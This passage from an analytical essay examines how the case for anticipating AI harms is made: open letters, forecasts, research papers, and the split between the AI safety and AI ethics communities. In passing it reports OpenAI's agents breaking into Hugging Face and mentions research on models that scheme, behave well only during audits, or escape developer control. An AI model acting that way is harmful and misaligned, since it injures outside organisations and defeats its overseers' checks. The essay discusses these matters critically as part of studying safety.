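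The pauses are evidence against the stronger claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI stopped valuable work without any agreement that its rivals would do the same, and said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman told a podcast the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. However, the first pause in training lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI still released its flagship model at the start of September. A company that can pause briefly after a public embarrassment may still be unable to sustain a long delay when nothing has gone wrong yet.

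Premise 4 requires only that competition leave too little precaution, even if it leaves some. OpenAI's monitoring is the best evidence for this. Before July, the company monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every case in which a model had tools, in training or in use. After the break-in, it decided that monitoring all such cases was worth about a fifth of the computing power involved. By its own later judgement, its earlier precautions were too weak, and other organisations were harmed as a result.

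That does not prove that competition was the cause. OpenAI may have misjudged the danger, and, as Askell and colleagues argued, even a company without rivals might take too little care. The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that developers left to themselves take too little care more clearly than they support the usual explanation, competition.

Anthropic's new policy requires the company to become more cautious whenever it has a clear lead, which offers a way to test whether competition is what keeps it from promising to pause. If Anthropic gained such a lead and carried on as before, that would show competition was an excuse. The test may never happen, because the requirement applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, and leading AI companies rarely stay far ahead for long.

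## How the case is made, and by which communities

Researchers urged AI developers to anticipate harm years before any company published a safety framework. They have made the case mainly in open letters, position papers, forecasts and the opening paragraphs of technical papers. Readers expect different amounts of proof from each, so some premises get careful support while others get none.

### The open letters of 2015 and 2023

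The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the two best-known open letters. The January 2015 letter followed a private conference that the institute organised. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reports in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the institute, funded the conference. More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total later passed 8,000.

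*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, calls for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do", it says. It mentions the possible end of disease and poverty but refers to harms only as "potential pitfalls". This made it easy to sign, since people who disagreed about what might go wrong could still agree to study it. The signatories included the three founders of DeepMind, Nick Bostrom, and Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory. *AI Magazine* printed the text the same year as a letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015).

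The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for much more. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

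The 2023 letter put the burden of proof on developers, who were to make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle. A footnote claims ample legal precedent and cites OECD principles as an example, but these require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A system could meet that standard and still leave reasonable doubt about its safety. The signatories also gave no reason for choosing a six-month pause. They asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and almost everyone would say no. It was harder to answer whether the next model after GPT-4 would create such a risk.

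The letter cited as evidence Bostrom's book on superintelligence and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by AI ethics researchers about the harms of large language models. The researchers objected in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. One of the researchers, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that suited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", she added.

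Critics noticed that Elon Musk, who signed both letters, had a personal interest. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and he had left OpenAI on poor terms. The same article reports that some signatures were forged, including those of LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, after which the institute began to verify new ones. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 30,000 signatures on 31 March, but the institute counted 27,565 on 5 May, perhaps because it had removed false names.

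None of this shows that the letter's argument was wrong, but the value of signatures as evidence depends on who signed and what they agreed to. The 2015 letter showed wide agreement on a modest request. The 2023 letter showed that many experts were worried, and the reaction to it showed that experts on AI's harms disagreed about which harms to worry about. In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote an open letter asking for the means to slow down, which is less than a pause.

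### Position papers and forecasts

In a position paper, researchers defend a recommendation instead of reporting a result. People on both sides write them. Casper and colleagues argue for process rules in one, and Bommasani proposes in another that NeurIPS lead a scientific consensus. A position paper gives them room to answer objections, which an open letter does not. But they also choose which evidence to discuss, so a reader needs to compare several position papers before trusting any of them.

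Forecasters assign probabilities to events that others only describe. Some of their questions are conditional. *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks what the world might be like once artificial general intelligence exists. Such questions make Nordmann's "if" explicit, and it stays explicit as long as people who quote the answers include it.

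Other forecasters try to identify the future events that would be most informative about a danger. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw simple networks of forecasting questions and tested the method on the debate about AI risk. For example, suppose an expert gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will escape its developer's control by 2030. If the expert would raise the 5% estimate to 17% after an escape and lower it to 2% without one, the question of whether a model will escape is informative. A question whose answer would leave the estimate at 5% isn't worth waiting for. The method helps with the evidence dilemma because people who postpone a decision can at least say what they are waiting to learn.

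### Three passages read closely

The opening and closing paragraphs of research papers reach fewer people than open letters do, but they show what researchers think their colleagues will accept without proof.

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a way to isolate dangerous AI models from the computers and networks around them. In their closing section, they concede that the systems they fear do not exist yet, so any discussion of the harms is speculative. They call this an evidence dilemma. They respond that history is "replete with examples" of problems that people noticed early and should have tackled sooner, such as climate change and social media. They conclude that computer scientists should take an "aggressively proactive approach" to AI safety.

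Mickens and colleagues support their two examples with references on early climate predictions, an oil company's own research, the date after which climate action comes too late, and a newspaper investigation of Facebook. They neither cite a source nor argue for the step from these cases to advanced AI, and they leave out early warnings that proved false. The examples also do not fit the dilemma they describe, because in their account of both cases, companies had evidence of harm and ignored or hid it. This is a good reason to act on existing evidence, but a weaker reason to act before there is any.

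In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) start from harms that have already happened. The paper, written for an AI ethics conference, is about systems that pursue goals with fewer instructions, act without a person in between, and plan further ahead. In the introduction, they cite studies of biased and abusive systems and note that companies keep deploying new kinds of system, often without strong regulation. They write that researchers in their field have responded by stressing the need to anticipate harms and not just react to them. They argue that progress is rapid, using examples from search, drug discovery and dialogue, but warn against both exaggerating and understating what the systems can do.

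The introduction does not explain why harms from older systems are a guide to harms from agentic ones, or whether earlier attempts at anticipation prevented anything. The rest of the paper supplies part of this argument. Chan and colleagues expected that training larger models on more data would make systems appreciably more agentic even without a breakthrough. They answered the objection that such systems would be too unreliable to deploy by arguing that investment and hype would overcome this barrier. This forecast has held up well, since people now use agents that work for long periods unsupervised. The harms they feared are harder to check, particularly a gradual loss of people's power to govern themselves.

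In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, written for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Roytburg and Miller begin by asserting that the need for such AI grows with every product release. They cite two works for the claim that markets favour usefulness over harmlessness, but none for the claim that AI is advancing towards artificial general intelligence at "a breakneck pace". They infer from this pace that the case for restraint is becoming more urgent. Some AI ethics researchers would reject that description of progress as AI companies' publicity.

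Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also open *What Is AI Safety?* by describing AI as proceeding at "breakneck speed". The phrase has become a convention, but the premise about late correction depends on AI's speed, and saying that AI is fast does not establish that it is too fast to correct.

### Five comparisons with past dangers

People who argue for anticipating harm tend to compare AI with dangers that turned out to be real. Someone who hears only these comparisons will overestimate how often early warnings come true, but each comparison supports a narrower claim.

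Casper and colleagues compare demands for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison gives people a reason to distrust research that a company controls. A former OpenAI researcher, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. However, tobacco companies denied a danger that their own research had revealed, whereas AI executives, as Transformer points out, often announce that their products could be catastrophic and then argue that they must build them before someone worse does. A company might gain from exaggerating a danger as well as from hiding it, so people can't judge how large the danger is from distrust alone.

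Climate change shows that scientists can foresee a harm decades ahead, and that companies may suppress the findings. It also resembles the race between AI developers, because each country benefits when others cut their emissions. But climate scientists relied on well-understood physics and a measurable trend, which is why Nordmann accepted their concern. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of catastrophe from an AI model's present abilities. In one respect, though, the case for acting early is stronger for AI. Climate damage builds up over decades, so late action still prevents some of it, but after an AI disaster of the kind Bostrom describes, it might be too late to prevent any of the harm.

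The *Challenger* disaster shows that past successes are weak evidence of safety and that managers can overrule a warning. But the shuttle's engineers had data on the seals and could suggest a modest precaution, waiting for warmer weather. Few warnings about advanced AI are that specific, and a company that takes precautions can lose its place in the market. NASA was also able to learn from the disaster, redesign the seals and fly again.

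Social media is the weakest of the five as an example of a warning that came true. Mickens and colleagues treat its effects on mental health and public information as known. Chan and colleagues, who cite studies of the same effects, write that there is "evidence on both sides" for many of them, and recommend caution mainly because the platforms are so large. Facebook alone had almost three billion users. But the uncertainty supports anticipating harm for a different reason, which is that if researchers still disagree after billions of people have used a product for years, waiting for harm to appear may not produce clear evidence.

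In one of several comparisons with nuclear weapons, Akhil recalls the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945, in which physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the United States not to use it on Japan. They warned of an arms race and suggested alternatives, such as exploding a bomb on an uninhabited island. The United States dropped two bombs that August, and the arms race followed. This shows that people who build a technology can foresee its political consequences and still have no control over how others use it. The physicists already faced the power problem in the Collingridge dilemma when they objected.

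The comparison with nuclear weapons is less useful as a guide to policy because, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to control. Restricting a general-purpose AI system also means giving up its benefits, whereas people lose little when a government restricts a bomb, which is built to destroy.

The 2023 letter cites different precedents to show that society can stop a technology. They are human cloning, inherited genetic modification, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. These examples support that claim, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous. Eugenics is also an odd choice for an argument about anticipating harm, since governments largely abandoned it after sterilising or killing many people in its name.

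### The epistemic culture of AI safety

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues published a study of the people who make these arguments. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. To learn how social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the community together, they mapped the origins of its main ideas and then analysed four sites where members develop and spread them.

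The case is made partly through online community-building, which includes career advice and web forums. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company because of what she has read, and then reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time. The people who shaped her choice of career also supply the knowledge she uses in it. To join one such forum, the AI Alignment Forum, a person needs the trust of existing members. According to Transformer, the forum's moderators do not consider professional work on the subject enough to qualify.

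The community also makes its case through forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Forecasts and papers put its concerns in a form that outsiders can use. For example, a legislator can quote a probability, and a company can adopt a test. Prize competitions draw new people to chosen problems. A list of contests on the EA Forum, where followers of effective altruism discuss how to do the most good, includes a safety competition with $250,000 in prizes. These activities can overlap. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners of a contest, run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, for arguments that might change its views about AI. The contest received 135 submissions and paid prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a study of existential risk.

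Ahmed and colleagues conclude that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and governments. The description is convincing, but they deliberately did not examine parallel communities such as AI ethics, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusual. Most academic fields also recruit students, share funders and reward work on favoured problems. How a community spreads a claim also does not show whether the claim is true.

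### Authority and money

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a stronger criticism in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, where "deep hype" means promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them now. Deep hype can keep attracting investment because its deadline never arrives, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He argues that investors who claim to protect humanity's future can also present risky bets as a moral duty, and that private companies come to seem the natural guardians of technology.

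This is a theoretical paper based on selected statements by leading figures, so it does not measure how much money such claims attract. It also groups together people who want different things. Belsunces Gonçalves associates concern for the far future with opposition to democratic regulation, but the signatories of the 2023 letter, many of whom worry about extinction, asked for new regulators, audits and legal liability. His criticism is stronger against companies that use the danger of AI as a reason to be trusted with it than against the argument itself. Money may explain why the argument has spread but not where it came from, since Wiener warned about machines outrunning their supervisors in 1960, when no such funding existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also mentions Wiener's warning.

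One reply to the charge of deep hype is that a warning with a date and a probability can be checked. Forecasters who make predictions about the next three years risk being publicly wrong. The charge is fair against warnings that AI will be dangerous "eventually", because they set no date by which they could be shown wrong.

Much of the field's money comes from a few donors. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the arrival of transformative AI. It also describes close ties between the organisations Coefficient funds and the companies they study. For example, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR's independence matters because it judged why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Such ties don't discredit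 its findings, but they are a reason to want a second investigator without them.

### Insularity

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers have cut themselves off from ordinary scientific criticism. Many of them live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, friends, partners and funders are often the same people. They publish on forums or as preprints, without peer review. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the older field.

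A group of researchers quoted in the article fears that a small circle of authors may read too much into signs that AI systems scheme against their users. The critics compare this work with research on language in apes fifty years ago, when scientists were too ready to find the result they hoped for. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

People in the field give several explanations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time at the pace of leading AI companies. Others point out that few people had the relevant skills, and that most academics dismissed the subject as fringe until recently. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Hiring someone familiar also saves the time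 needed to vet a stranger.

David Krueger, an AI safety professor who co-wrote both the Casper et al. and Chan et al. papers, is less forgiving. When he asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

The answer that outside review is too slow has some merit, because a review that arrives after a model has been replaced is of little use to its developers. But the answer is partly circular, because researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years skip outside review for lack of time, and outside review is one way to test that expectation. The contest that paid people to challenge Open Philanthropy's views is a better answer. It would have been better still if people who did not share those views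 had judged the entries.

### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think part of the problem is how researchers define the field. They defend the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Testing a hiring model for bias would therefore be AI safety research, as would studying how to keep control of a superintelligence.

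Most safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many apply a different one in practice. Some describe the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Work on bias, privacy or misinformation then seems marginal. The choice of definition matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts a government consults.

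Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of the term would serve people best, rather than what it already means. They favor the broad one because it makes researchers judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. Someone who thinks extinction deserves more money than bias can still say so, but has to argue from the size and probability of the harms rather than dismiss bias as a different subject. One possible drawback of a broad definition is that a government institute responsible for every harm from AI might spend its time on the ones that are easiest to measure, which Casper and colleagues already see as a problem.

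### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then checked the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Papers that used only safety terms were classed as pure safety, those that used only ethics terms as pure ethics, and those that used both as mixed. The two pure groups were almost the same size, at 44.6% and 45.9% of papers, and 9.5% were mixed.

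They then built one network that linked authors who had written together and another that linked papers with authors in common. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group:

| | Both groups | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| Authors, without the 400 best connected | 90.7% | 83.5% | 82.2% |
| Papers | 71.2% | 46.5% | 61.6% |

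The links between the groups depend on a small number of people and papers. Removing the best-connected authors from the network increases homophily among those who remain, and 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels and rewired the links at random 1,000 times, and found that chance could not plausibly explain the separation.

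The headline figure probably exaggerates the divide. For every 100 links between safety and ethics authors, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links (83.1%) are within a group. This total doesn't include links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the authors in this network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these authors out or assigned each of them to a side, and either choice would hide some of the contact between the communities.

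The study also doesn't compare its result with other fields. Specialists in any two subjects mostly write with their own colleagues, so it would help to know the figure for, say, robotics and translation. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints to avoid work without peer review, so they missed much of what safety researchers write. The study shows that the two groups are separate, but it doesn't show that hostility is the cause.

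Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities study. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. They used software to group titles and abstracts by topic, and classified the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers dealt more with anticipating risks from what AI systems can do. Both communities worried about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

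Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the communities can deal with their differences. They can attack each other, refuse to discuss the disagreement, share conferences while talking past each other, or practice critical bridging, which the paper recommends. In critical bridging, people state openly where they disagree and work together on problems they share. This seems sensible for a problem such as opaque systems, where an explanation of a model's decision could help both a rejected applicant and a developer trying to detect deception. Critical bridging does not settle how to divide a budget between problems the communities do not share.

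### Two requests for foresight

It would be wrong to conclude from this review that only safety researchers look ahead. Chan and colleagues describe anticipation as something the ethics community already demands, and Katzman and colleagues' framework is a recent example. The communities ask for different kinds of foresight:

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms | Catastrophe or loss of control, often from future systems | Discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power, often continuing present patterns |
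| Whose knowledge | Mainly technical researchers and forecasters | Also social scientists, lawyers and the people affected |
| What evidence | Tests of capabilities, controlled demonstrations, forecasts and theory | Documented cases, audits and the history of institutions |

Many researchers do not fit these tendencies. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, safety researchers treat making AI follow human values as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Ethics researchers commonly complain that safety research draws attention away from present harms, and safety researchers that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

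Both kinds of foresight could apply to the hiring model. A safety researcher might ask whether the model has learned to satisfy the company's measure of a good employee without finding good employees. An ethics researcher might ask who chose that measure and whether anyone consulted the applicants. The safety researcher could miss an unfair measure that works as the managers intended, while the ethics researcher could miss a model that behaves well during an audit but differently afterwards.

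Harms with precedents are easier to foresee but usually also easier to correct, so the two versions of the argument have opposite weaknesses. Chan and colleagues tried to combine the two versions by starting from documented harms and asking how they would change as systems acted more independently. They cited a single rent-setting program that may have helped raise rents across the United States. No individual decision by such a program looks dangerous, and a tenant who pays too much cannot tell that thousands of others do too.
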